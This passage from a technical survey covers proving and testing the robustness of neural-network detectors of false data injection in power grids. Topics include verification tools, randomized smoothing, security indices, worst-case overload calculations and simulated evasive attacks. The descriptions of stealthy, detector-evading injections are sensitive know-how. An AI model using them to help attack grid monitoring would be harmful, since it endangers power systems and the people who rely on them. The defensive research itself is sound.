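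Sampling error widens the range in the worked example at both ends. With 1,000 independent snapshots, the proportion that the analyst can prove safe and the proportion that withstands the best attack found are each uncertain by about 3 percentage points. For future snapshots of the same kind, the worst-case detection rate then lies between about 42% and 64%, and the degradation between about 33 and 55 percentage points. Most of the width still comes from the gap between the two proportions, so the utility would gain more from a better attack or a tighter proof than from another thousand snapshots.

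Grid data often violates the independence assumption. Snapshots taken a minute apart are nearly identical, and a thousand from a single winter day may carry little more information than a few dozen spread over the year. The winter snapshots also miss the summer peak and spring maintenance outages. A careful tester draws snapshots from different seasons and network configurations, and calculates the uncertainty from the number of separate days or episodes rather than the number of snapshots.

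The false-alarm rate needs the same treatment. For the detector just described, Hoque and colleagues aimed for 5% on the 118-bus grid and measured 1.1%, from one alarm in 90 normal runs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 6%. Normal data are much easier to collect than attacks, so a utility with a year of archived readings can usually estimate the false-alarm rate far more precisely before it starts testing attacks.

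## Formal verification of detector networks

Formal verification can prove that a neural network has a property for every input in a set, which avoids the sampling error of testing only examples from that set. A trained network is a fixed formula, so whether a detector raises an alarm for every manipulation in a given set is a mathematical question with a definite answer. Power-system researchers have mostly applied formal verification to networks that predict a grid's security, stability or cheapest dispatch, and much less often to attack detectors, although the mathematics is the same.

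### Minimising the score over a set

A detector with an alarm threshold of zero raises an alarm on every input in a set exactly when the lowest score in the set is positive. Proving this requires a positive lower bound on the score over the whole set.

Most of the networks in this work consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). A very small detector with two readings might compute

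score = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 0.5

At the readings (1, 1), the score is 0.5 and the detector raises an alarm. If an attacker can change each reading independently by up to 0.1, the lowest score they can reach is 1.8 − 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, by lowering x₁ to 0.9 and raising x₂ to 1.1, so no change of this size evades the detector. With changes of up to 0.2, the lowest score is 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the attacker can evade the detector.

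If both meters measure the same flow, then x₁ = x₂ and the score simplifies to x₁ − 0.5. Its minimum under changes of up to 0.2 is 0.3, so the unchanged detector is safe again. The successful attack required contradictory readings, which this constraint rules out. Adding a true physical constraint can only remove inputs from the set, so the minimum stays the same or rises.

However, the constraint has to match the check that enforces it. If the residual test allows the two readings to differ by 0.1, the minimum drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and if it allows a difference of 0.3, the minimum is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. An analyst who assumed the readings were exactly equal would miss the attacks that this tolerance allows.

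### ReLU units as binary choices

In a real network, one layer's outputs feed the next, and nobody can find the lowest score by inspection. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, brought an exact method to power systems. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. Let v be its input, z its output, and L and U a lower and an upper limit on v, with L negative and U positive. A variable r that can only be 0 or 1 records the choice:

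z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ v − L(1 − r), z ≤ U·r

The first and third conditions give z = v when r = 1, and the second and fourth give z = 0 when r = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables.

The networks have two outputs, one for each label, and assign the label with the larger output. An optimisation program takes the output for the reference input's label, subtracts the other output, and minimises this margin over all inputs within a distance ε of the reference input. If the solver proves that it has found the minimum, and the minimum is positive, every input in that region has the same label. A second version finds the smallest ε at which the label changes.

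Repeating the first calculation for many samples gives the adversarial accuracy, the share of samples that the network labels correctly under every change within ε. At ε = 0, it equals ordinary accuracy. For a detector, this share over attacked snapshots alone would be a certified detection rate, which sets the upper end of the chain of bounds on degradation.

Verification is difficult because a network with 150 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁵⁰ on-off patterns, and the solver has to rule out most of them in large groups. To help the solver, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used interval arithmetic, which tightens the bounds L and U by tracking the range of values that can reach each unit. A unit whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no binary choice. They also retrained each network with 80% of its weights set to zero.

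### Results on 9-, 14- and 162-bus systems

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to networks that classify operating points as safe or unsafe. None of these networks detects attacks. In all four case studies, "safe" includes N-1 security, meaning that the grid stays within its limits after losing any single line on a given list. The 14-bus case also requires small-signal stability, meaning that the grid settles after a small disturbance. Distances are percentages of each input's range. The table gives figures for the networks with 80% of their weights removed.

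| Case | Inputs | ReLUs | Test accuracy | Samples with a false label change within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus, DC model | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 14-bus, AC model and small-signal stability | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | under 1% |
| 162-bus, DC model | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | under 1% |
| 162-bus, AC model with uncertain loads and wind | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

The last column excludes both samples that the network misclassified from the start and justified label changes. A label change is justified when a small change of input moves an operating point across the true boundary between safe and unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore checked each counterexample with a conventional calculation. For a detector, keeping the attacker's goal as a condition serves the same purpose.

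Counterexamples are also useful for training. After 1,152 of them were added to the training data for the 9-bus system, the share of test samples with a false label change within 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

Physics has the same effect in full-scale tests as in the two-reading example. For the 162-bus system, the verifier computed how far every input could rise from zero generation before the network called any point safe. It gave 59.4% without a power-balance constraint and 65.2% with one, while a direct calculation on the grid model gave the true value of 66.2%. For the 9-bus system, the verifier computed the largest wind output that the network would accept. Without power balance, the result was 97.4% of capacity, at a point with so little load that another generator would have had to absorb the wind power. With power balance, it was 90.3%,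 close to the true 92.5%. The remaining gaps come from the network's own error, which no verifier can remove.

Removing network weights cut the average solving time for a set of 9-bus problems from 5.5 seconds to 0.3 seconds. On the 162-bus system, the solver took 22 seconds for the sparse network with the power balance included, but had not produced an answer for the dense one after 50 minutes.

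### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Newer verifiers avoid most of the binary choices by computing a guaranteed but approximate bound and refining it only where necessary. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain for control engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. When a ReLU's input v can be positive or negative, the verifier bounds the ReLU's output between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the lower one is αv, with any slope α from 0 to 1. The verifier works backwards from the output layer, replacing each unit with whichever line makes the score lower. The result is a linear function of the inputs that lies below the true score everywhere in the box, and its minimum over the box is easy to calculate. A pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

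Consider a detector with a single input s between −2 and 2 and the score ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) + 0.3. The true minimum is 0.3, because the first unit's output is never smaller than the second's. Interval arithmetic treats the two units separately, so it subtracts the highest output of the second, 2, from the lowest output of the first, 0, and gives a bound of −1.7. Bounding each unit with straight lines, using the best slope α, gives −0.2. This is much closer but still negative, so the result is "unknown".

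Branch-and-bound handles such cases by splitting the problem. For s below zero, the second unit is off and the score is at least 0.3. For s above zero, both units are on and the score is exactly 1.3. This single split is enough to prove a result that was previously unknown. The β in the verifier's name refers to multipliers that incorporate such splits into the bound.

α,β-CROWN first briefly searches for an attack, since one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. It then tries a bound that is quick to compute, and finally splits the problem repeatedly on a graphics processor (GPU), which can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive. Splitting on inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of sixty meter readings just once would produce 2⁶⁰ boxes, about a billion billion, so a verifier for a grid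 detector has to split on ReLUs or on a few carefully chosen inputs.

The method also handles squares, products, sines and cosines, so it could cover an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error or the AC power-flow equations without reducing them to ReLUs.

### Power-flow constraints in a verifier

General-purpose verifiers accept boxes as input sets, but not the feasible set itself. For control problems, Li and colleagues describe moving the condition from the input set into the property to be proved. For a grid detector, the analyst would ask the verifier to prove that, at every point in the box, the residual test raises an alarm, the detector raises an alarm, or the attack misses its goal. The box can then be larger than the feasible set, because manipulations that fail the residual test satisfy the property automatically.

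*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) uses Lagrange multipliers instead. It adds each linear constraint to the score, multiplied by a freely chosen number λ. In the two-reading example with changes of up to 0.2, adding λ(x₁ − x₂) does not change the score of any input that satisfies x₁ = x₂, so the minimum of the new score over the whole box is a valid lower bound on the constrained minimum for every λ. With λ = 0 the bound is −0.1, as before. With λ = −0.5 it rises to 0.1, and with λ = −1 the x₂ terms cancel and it reaches 0.3, the true constrained minimum. Gradient methods, which GPUs run quickly, can search for the best multiplier.

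Chevalier and colleagues tested this encoding only on a four-bus grid and a network with four ReLUs. The bound computed before branching was tight enough to prove the property in two of six settings, while an exact solver confirmed it in all six. They left integration of the method into α,β-CROWN for future work.

Their large experiment did not need the encoding. A network with 1,000 ReLUs predicted the cheapest dispatch for the 300-bus system, and they checked whether any combination of loads within 25% of nominal would make the predicted dispatch exceed one of 68 generator limits. With the limits raised by 20%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that none would. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, had not finished after an hour. At lower limits, where violations existed, α,β-CROWN found one in about 6 seconds and Gurobi in about 40.

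To check all 68 limits together, they appended layers to the network that compute the worst violation, using the identity min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y). A similar identity for the maximum would help verify a detector that must raise at least one alarm during a 30-minute attack. The analyst would join thirty copies of the detector and prove that the highest of the thirty scores is always positive. Computing the maximum adds only 29 ReLUs, but the analyst would have to bound thirty times as many inputs and detector units.

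### Certifying stability networks

Transient stability is the ability of generators to stay synchronized after a large fault. Simulating it is slow, so researchers train networks to predict it. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, verified such a network for a 500-bus model of part of South Carolina, with 206 loads and 60 generating units. For 1,000 random operating points, they tested whether the predicted label could change if every generator and load varied by up to 5%. The attack search found variations that changed the label for 63.4% of the points, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that none existed for 36.2%. The other 0.4% remained unresolved, and the average time was 0.196 seconds per point.

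The low unresolved share is encouraging for detectors because nearly every case either yielded an attack or was proved safe. But the box let generation and load vary separately without having to match, so some of the 63.4% may be points at which the grid could never operate. The proofs also cover only the network's label, which was wrong for about 1% of ordinary cases, and not the behaviour of the generators.

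Su and Zhao then used the verifier to choose a dispatch. The cheapest plan cost $19,035.60, but random sampling in a wider range of conditions found two unstable cases. Requiring a verified margin moved about 26 MW from one generator to another and raised the cost by $22.20.

Several stability papers combine proof with sampling. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) checks a stability condition on a mesh of points and adds a margin for the gaps between them. The margin depends on an estimate of how fast the condition can change, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) proves stability in a core region and gives only probabilities of stability outside it. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability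 Analysis* (2026) draws samples and retrains on any counterexamples until no more are found. This test is demanding, but it still has sampling error, which a proof would remove.

### Larger grids and the state of detector certification

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified networks for a 793-bus grid, the largest in this line of work. Their networks predict the cheapest AC operating point from the loads, and the verifier bounds how far a prediction can exceed the grid's limits. For one type of network on this grid, the worst generator violation among 5,000 test cases was 0.75 per unit, while the proved bound was 3,820 per unit. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. If 1 per unit is the customary 100 MW, it is about 29 times the system's total load.

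The bound became informative when the researchers changed the training. They added a penalty, based on the verifier's quick bounds, that favors networks that are easy to verify as well as accurate. The proved bound then fell to 4.66, against a worst test case of 0.76, so the true worst case lies between the two. Training took 42% longer. Some of the remaining gap comes from the five-minute limit per bound, and some from the nonlinear equations that convert predicted voltages into power. A utility that wants a provable detector should therefore make verifiability a requirement before training, since even a good verifier may fail to prove a useful bound for an ordinary network.

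*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends a verification tool to graph neural networks, the type that Boyaci and colleagues used for attack detection. The tool can bound the output when both the bus data and the line data are uncertain, and its demonstrations include power flow on a 24-bus grid. It also has a benchmark for malware classifiers that permits only changes that leave the malicious program working. This is close to what verifying a grid detector requires, because the attacker's goal stays fixed while the disguise varies.

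No published work appears to certify an attack detector on a grid of realistic size against all physically consistent manipulations. Separate studies have produced proofs for grids of several hundred buses, an encoding for power-flow constraints tested on four buses, and detectors, though nobody has trained these detectors for verification. The mathematics does not seem to rule out combining these parts, but how tight the resulting bound would be is unknown.

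### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's interior, so it works for networks of any size. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the majority verdict. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would raise an alarm, and p is more than half, the majority verdict stays "alarm" for every change shorter than

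R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the formula for two classes. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.128.

The formula comes from the worst-case detector consistent with p, whose boundary is a flat surface at distance R from the input. Moving the input 0.05 towards that surface lowers the share of alarms from 90% to 78%, and moving it 0.128 lowers the share to 50%, at which point alarms are no longer the majority. Any other detector with the same p raises at least as many alarms after a shift of the same size.

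Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Su and Zhao therefore class the guarantee as probabilistic, unlike that of α,β-CROWN. Sampling also limits the radius the defender can certify. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies raise an alarm, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p exceeds 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.25 at the same σ.

The radius measures the combined length of all the changes, which makes it small for detectors with many inputs. If a detector has 34 inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, an attacker who moves every input by 0.1 makes a change of length 0.58, more than four times the radius of 0.128. More noise enlarges the radius but also makes normal and attacked inputs harder to tell apart. Hoque and colleagues found that smoothing raised their detector's false-alarm rate.

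Smoothing certifies a radius for each input, not an overall score. To get a certified detection rate for changes up to a given length, a utility has to count the attacked snapshots that the detector catches with at least that radius. Suppose the smoothed detector catches four of five attacked snapshots, with radii of 0.30, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05, and misses the fifth. The certified detection rate is 60% against changes of length up to 0.10, and 40% against changes of length up to 0.15. The missed attack doesn't count even if its radius is large, because that radius certifies the wrong label.

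Such a rate describes one detector on one set of snapshots. A utility with detectors at fifty substations, each trained on local data, needs a separate rate for each detector and has to allow for sampling error before applying it to next year's attacks. Each certificate also relies on sampling, and the errors add up across certificates. At 99.9% confidence, about one in a thousand certificates could be wrong.

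### When the proof does not match the detector in service

When a detector works on processed features, the input set can easily leave out real attacks. If two of the inputs are the variability of a current over half a second and its average, a box around them contains pairs that no waveform could produce and may exclude a pair that an attacker can reach. The safest remedy is to include the processing steps in the formula and put the box around the raw readings. The set also depends on the grid's configuration, so it needs to be recalculated after a line outage.

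A proof also holds only for the exact weights the analyst verified. Even rounding the weights to fit a smaller processor creates a different network. Tumlin and colleagues account for rounding by treating the weights as uncertain. In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, they let all the weights in one layer vary by 0.2% of their range, roughly the error of 8-bit rounding, and proved the label safe for 69 of 100 images. An earlier method did so for 13. Retraining changes the weights far more, so it requires a new proof. At Su and Zhao's average speed, verifying 1,000 snapshots again would take a little over three minutes, so a utility could do this routinely before putting each new version into service.

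Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built test problems whose correct answers they could prove by hand, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in popular verifiers. Until then, the field's annual competition had settled disagreements between tools by majority vote. A utility that relies on a certificate can reduce this risk by running a second, independent verifier and by attacking the certified snapshots, since one successful attack inside the certified set would show that the proof is faulty.

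## How much physical harm an undetected attack can do

A certified detection rate limits how many attacks a detector can miss, but not how much damage the missed attacks do to the grid. Suppose one detector catches 95% of a utility's test attacks and misses the ones that hide the largest overloads. Another catches 60% and misses only attacks that falsify a line's flow by less than 5 MW. The second detector protects the grid better despite its lower detection rate. To measure harm, an analyst has to trace how the false readings affect the control centre's actions and how those actions affect the equipment.

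### From a false reading to an overload

In a simple example, a line rated at 100 MW joins two regions. The west has a cheap power plant and 180 MW of load, and the east has an expensive plant and 300 MW of load. The dispatch program runs the western plant at 280 MW, which covers the western load and fills the line. An attacker then alters the readings so that 18 MW of the eastern load appears to be in the west. The false readings agree with one another and the total load looks normal, so the residual test does not detect the attack.

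| Moment | Western plant | Line flow in the estimate | True line flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 280 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| False readings begin | 280 MW | 82 MW | 100 MW |
| One dispatch interval later | 288 MW | 90 MW | 108 MW |
| Two more intervals later | 298 MW | 100 MW | 118 MW |

The false readings have no physical effect until the dispatch program acts on them. It now calculates 18 MW of spare capacity on the line, so it raises the western plant's output by 8 MW, the most the plant can add per interval. The line then carries 108 MW while its reading shows 90 MW, which gives an operator no reason to intervene. If the line had been only half loaded, the same false readings would not have changed the plant's output, because the line's rating would not have been limiting that cheap plant.

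An overload of 8% makes the line heat up and sag but does not immediately cause an outage. Grid operators usually allow a higher rating for short periods. Protective relays measure the current at the substation, so false data sent to the control centre does not affect them. If the relays disconnect the line, they protect the equipment, but the line's power shifts to other lines. A wider blackout requires some of those lines to overload and trip as well.

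Some control equipment acts on the grid's estimated state without an operator. Afrin and Ardakanian (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, simulated a local distribution grid where a neural network estimates the voltages and a transformer adjusts its tap setting based on those estimates. In one simulated day, an attack tuned to pass the residual test at least 95% of the time caused 74 needless tap changes and 23 voltage violations. A simpler attack, tuned to pass equally often, caused 13 needless changes and no violations.

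They also found that the size of the estimation error is a poor guide to harm. An error matters only if it moves the estimate across a limit. Two of their attacks produced the same root-mean-square error in the estimated voltages, 0.23, but the control centre would still have judged correctly whether a voltage was outside its limits in 73% of cases under one attack and only 46% under the other.

### The security index

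An attacker can do none of this without control of enough meters. The security index of a meter is the smallest number of meters, including that one, that an attacker must alter together to falsify its reading without changing the residual. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) defines the index for meter k as

αₖ = min ‖a‖₀ subject to a = Hc and aₖ = 1

where ‖a‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in a, the vector of changes to the readings. In the three-meter example used earlier, every stealthy injection alters all three readings, so each meter has an index of 3. Larger grids can have lower values. The smallest stealthy attack on the 14-bus system in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) alters only two measurements.

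*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012) proved that calculating the index is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The same paper gives a fast, exact method for grids with full metering. In the DC model, flows depend only on differences between phase angles, so an attacker can divide the network in two and shift every angle on one side by the same amount. This changes only the flows on the lines that cross the division and the power balance at the buses where those lines end. The attack that alters the fewest meters uses the division with the fewest meters on those lines and buses, which standard minimum-cut algorithms can find. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) points to a second class of grids for which a simpler relaxed problem also gives the exact answer. For the partly metered 118-bus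 system, the 2012 paper gives only estimates.

The index measures the attacker's effort, not the damage. A meter with an index of 2 may be on a line that no false reading could overload. Counting meters can also overstate the effort, since an intruder who breaks into one substation gateway may gain control of sixty readings at once. According to the 2010 study, the index can be extended to such cases. The index is probably best used for screening. If a meter's index exceeds the number of readings the attacker can alter, the attacker can falsify that meter's reading only within the tolerance of the residual test.

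### Two-level optimisation

To calculate the damage, an analyst can solve the attacker's problem with the operator's problem inside it. The attacker chooses false loads that maximise the true flow on a target line, knowing that the dispatch program will respond with the cheapest generation for those loads:

maximise F(g*(c), d) over c

Here c is the false shift in the estimated state, d is the true loads, and F is the true flow on the target line. The inner solution g*(c) is the cheapest generation that serves the false loads while keeping every estimated flow within its rating. Analysts usually cap the apparent change in each load, often at 10%, because operators would notice a larger one. They also usually cap the total size of c, as a rough substitute for limiting the number of meters attacked.

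The two-region grid is small enough to solve by inspection. With a 10% cap, the attacker can add at most 18 MW to the apparent western load, so the worst true flow is 118 MW.

*Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) solved the problem for a 24-bus grid. It replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions, which require a yes-or-no variable for each line or generator limit, much as a verifier requires one for each ReLU. A solver can then prove that it has found the worst attack, but the number of yes-or-no variables grows quickly with the size of the grid. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) counted 480 of them for the 118-bus system and 6,446 for a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses.

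By including a line's limit only when it mattered, they cut the 118-bus problem to 122 variables on average and still obtained true optima. They could not do this for the Polish grid. Instead, they combined attacks found by faster methods, which give lower bounds on the worst flow, with an upper bound:

true flow ≤ rating + largest hidden gap

The hidden gap is the difference between the true and estimated flows. The dispatch program keeps the estimated flow within the rating, so the true flow can exceed the rating by at most the gap. A linear program finds the largest gap in seconds. In the two-region grid, the rating is 100 MW and the largest gap is 18 MW, so the true flow can be at most 118 MW, and the attack reaches this bound. Chu and colleagues proved that the bound is exact whenever the dispatch after the attack brings the estimated flow up to the rating.

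| Study | Grid | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 24 buses, normal ratings | No overload, even with every meter under the attacker's control | True optimum in the DC model |
| Liang and colleagues | 24 buses, ratings halved | Overloads | True optimum in the DC model |
| Chu and colleagues, 2017 | 118 buses | Overloads on nearly every congested line | True optimum in the DC model |
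| Chu and colleagues, 2017 | 2,383 buses | Overloads on nearly every congested line | Lower and upper bounds, which meet in some cases |

Liang and colleagues used AC equations to replay an attack on the grid with halved ratings, and the attack overloaded the target line and three others. The two 24-bus results differ because spare transmission capacity protects the grid. An attacker can exploit only a limit that already constrains the dispatch or nearly does.

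The exceptions among the congested lines were those connecting power plants that have no local load. The flow on such a line equals the plant's output, which the control centre knows, so the attacker cannot disguise the flow by misreporting where load is located.

### Operating the grid to survive any single outage

None of these dispatch models includes N-1 security, the practice of running the grid so that it can lose any one component without an overload. Suppose two identical lines join the two regions, each rated at 100 MW and able to carry 115 MW for a short time. If one trips, the other has to carry everything, so a dispatch program with N-1 security limits the total to 115 MW, or 57.5 MW per line. An attacker who hides 18 MW raises the total to 133 MW. Each line then carries 66.5 MW, well below its rating. An overload occurs only if one line trips, which leaves the other about 16%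 above its short-term limit.

Sankar, Kosut and their colleagues found the same pattern on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. They reported this in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause...* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They assumed an attacker who knows the grid and every detail of the operator's contingency analysis and dispatch software.

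Before the attack, 25 lines and transformers would have exceeded 90% of their short-term limits after some single outage. An attacker who could change apparent loads by at most 10% could overload 8 of these 25, but only if the specified outage also happened. Seven of the eight overloads were below 10%, and the worst was about 11%. In normal operation, attacks on the five most heavily loaded branches caused no overload, even when the attacker could change apparent loads by 90%. Raising the cap to 100% gave a predicted overload of about 2% on one line, but the false readings would also have produced 24,773 violations in contingency analysis, too many for control room operators to overlook.

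The attacks also required control of a very large number of meters. One falsified the state at 250 load buses and needed control of the meters at more than 800 buses, almost half the system. A less informed attacker, who assumed that the operator used a simple dispatch program without N-1 limits, predicted an overload that never occurred. The target was loaded to only 77% and did not constrain the real dispatch.

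Chu and colleagues conclude that false data injection is extremely unlikely to damage a grid run this way. The evidence is good but not a proof, because the solver is not guaranteed to find the worst attack. In some runs, allowing a larger attack produced a smaller overload, which cannot happen if the solver finds the optimum every time. The 2020 paper describes its all-knowing attacker as giving an upper bound on risk. However, that holds only if the solver finds the worst attack, and the 2019 paper states that its solver gives only a lower bound on the worst flow. Neither paper reports an upper bound like the one for the Polish grid.

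The conclusion also depends on how the grid is run. In the simulations, contingency analysis always works and no line starts above 90% of its normal rating. But during the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator's tools did not work for hours. The simulated attacker makes load appear in the wrong places but does not falsify breaker positions or generator outputs. The result applies only to overloaded transmission lines. Most local distribution grids do not have N-1 security, and the voltage violations that Afrin and Ardakanian simulated do not require an outage.

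The two papers differ on how reassuring it is that the attack needs an outage. In 2019, Chu and colleagues considered it plausible that a sophisticated attacker would cause the outage or learn when one was likely. In 2020, they argued that anyone able to trip lines would not need false data, and that a small overload leaves time to fix the outage before the overloaded line trips. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the false readings would still hide the overload. Operators would know that a line was out but not that the repair was urgent.

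### Deviation against false alarms

A fixed 10% cap on load changes is a crude model of detection. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) links harm directly to the alarm threshold. It assumes an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold and always stays just below it. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate is useless. The paper instead plots the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

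The metric can distinguish between detectors that perform equally well on ordinary attacks. Suppose a detector predicts each flow reading and raises an alarm when the reading differs from the prediction by more than 5 MW. An attacker can then falsify every reading by 5 MW without being detected. A cumulative-sum test might subtract an allowance of 1 MW from each error, add up what remains, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 5 MW. Against this test, the attacker can falsify one reading by 6 MW but each later one by only 1 MW.

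Urbina and colleagues compared two detection tests on a room-sized water treatment plant, where the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. A cumulative-sum test prevented the overflow while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. A test that judged each reading separately prevented it only at thresholds that caused many false alarms.

In simulated attacks on the equipment that controls a grid's frequency, a detector whose model used both control commands and measurements allowed roughly a tenth of the frequency deviation allowed by a detector that used only past measurements. A controller that corrected accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz despite the attack, while a simpler controller left it permanently off target. This benefit did not extend to attacks that falsify sensor readings.

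The attacks in these experiments maximise the deviation one step at a time, which may not produce the worst result over a whole attack. No threshold can stop an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators, because they can keep the detector's error signal near zero while driving the system anywhere. A stealthy injection likewise keeps the residual near zero, so the deviation it can cause has no limit at any threshold unless another check restricts it.

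A utility could draw this plot for a learned detector, with hidden megawatts as the deviation. Suppose that in the two-region grid, a threshold that gives one false alarm a week catches every shift above 5% of the western load, and a threshold that gives one a day catches every shift above 3%. The worst true flows are then 109 MW and 105.4 MW. The utility can decide whether reducing the worst flow by 3.6 MW justifies six extra false alarms a week, which is more practical than deciding how much a few points of detection rate matter.

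When random disturbances matter, the probability of harm may be more useful to know than the maximum harm. Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) estimate the probability that a stealthy attack pushes critical parts of a system outside their safe region.

### Evading a learned detector as well

A learned detector adds a constraint to the attacker's problem, so it can only lower the worst harm or leave it unchanged. The rating-plus-gap bound therefore still holds with a detector. The detector's contribution is the amount by which it reduces the worst harm.

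*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) shows how evading a detector can change the harm an attack does. The attacker starts with a false shift c in the state and adds a second shift δ to fool a neural-network detector. The total change to the readings is H(c + δ), which still passes the residual test. The paper allows δ to alter only the state variables that c already alters, so the attacker needs no extra meters. But δ also changes the loads that the dispatch program uses. If the attacker in the two-region grid can evade the detector only by reducing the apparent shift from 18 MW to 10 MW, the worst flow falls from 118 MW to 110 MW, so the detector removes almost half of the overload even though it misses the attack.

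Some detectors may contribute much less. Xiao and Weng found that a learned detector based on reconstruction error missed more of their physically consistent attacks than the residual test did, at every setting they compared.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) measures evasion and impact together on the 300-bus system. A neural network generates the attack from past measurements. The attack evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time on average, even though they had trained on examples of it. It also distorted the estimated loads by an average of 22% of total demand. This measure counts a megawatt moved from one bus to another twice, so if the errors sum to zero across the system, about 11% of demand appears at the wrong bus.

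That is a large distortion, but Islam and colleagues did not calculate whether the resulting dispatch would overload a line. Their combined score multiplies average evasion by average distortion, so it does not show that the same attacks were both well hidden and harmful. The detectors may catch the attacks that misplace the most load. The method is also heuristic, so another attack could evade detection more often and cause more distortion.

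Finding a true optimum is even harder under the full AC equations. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility of Conducting AC False Data Injection Attack in Power Systems* (2025) replaces this nonlinear problem with a simpler relaxed one. If the relaxed problem still allows every feasible attack and has no solution, then no feasible attack exists.

In the DC model, an analyst could add the detector's ReLUs to the two-level problem and have one solver search for the most harmful attack that evades the detector. This would probably be too slow on a large grid. A more practical approach is to replace the assumed 10% cap on load shifts with a proved one. If a verifier proves that the detector raises an alarm for every stealthy injection that shifts any load by more than a given amount, that amount becomes the cap, and a linear program converts it into a limit on the overload in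 megawatts.

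## Simulated attacks on grid detectors

Nobody has yet proved an upper bound on evasion for a detector on a grid of realistic size, so most of the evidence comes from simulated attacks. Each successful attack gives a lower bound that holds for one benchmark grid and one set of assumptions about the attacker. Those assumptions vary so much that detection rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

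### Full knowledge of the grid and the detector

The first experiments borrowed their methods from image recognition. Zografopoulos and colleagues place Sayghe and colleagues' 2020 paper on state estimation among the early studies that adapted techniques such as the fast gradient sign method. This method uses the gradient, the rate at which the detector's score changes with each input. It moves every input by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the attack look more normal, without accounting for power flow.

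Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, simulated a physically constrained attack. The attacker knows the grid model and everything about the detector, but may make only changes that leave the residual unchanged. The tests used the DC model of the 118-bus system, and the attacker controlled 75 to 90 of its 186 line-flow readings. The detector, a plain neural network, caught 98.6% of ordinary injections. Its accuracy of 98.9% on roughly balanced data implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. The same detector caught between 0.9% and 18.9% of the evasive attacks.

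This attacker could still change readings while satisfying the physical constraint. With 186 readings and 117 unknown angles, the residual test imposes 69 independent conditions. An attacker who controls 75 readings therefore has at least 6 independent ways to change them without affecting the residual, and one who controls 90 has at least 21. Detection rates were lowest with 75 readings, so which readings the attacker controls probably matters more than how many.

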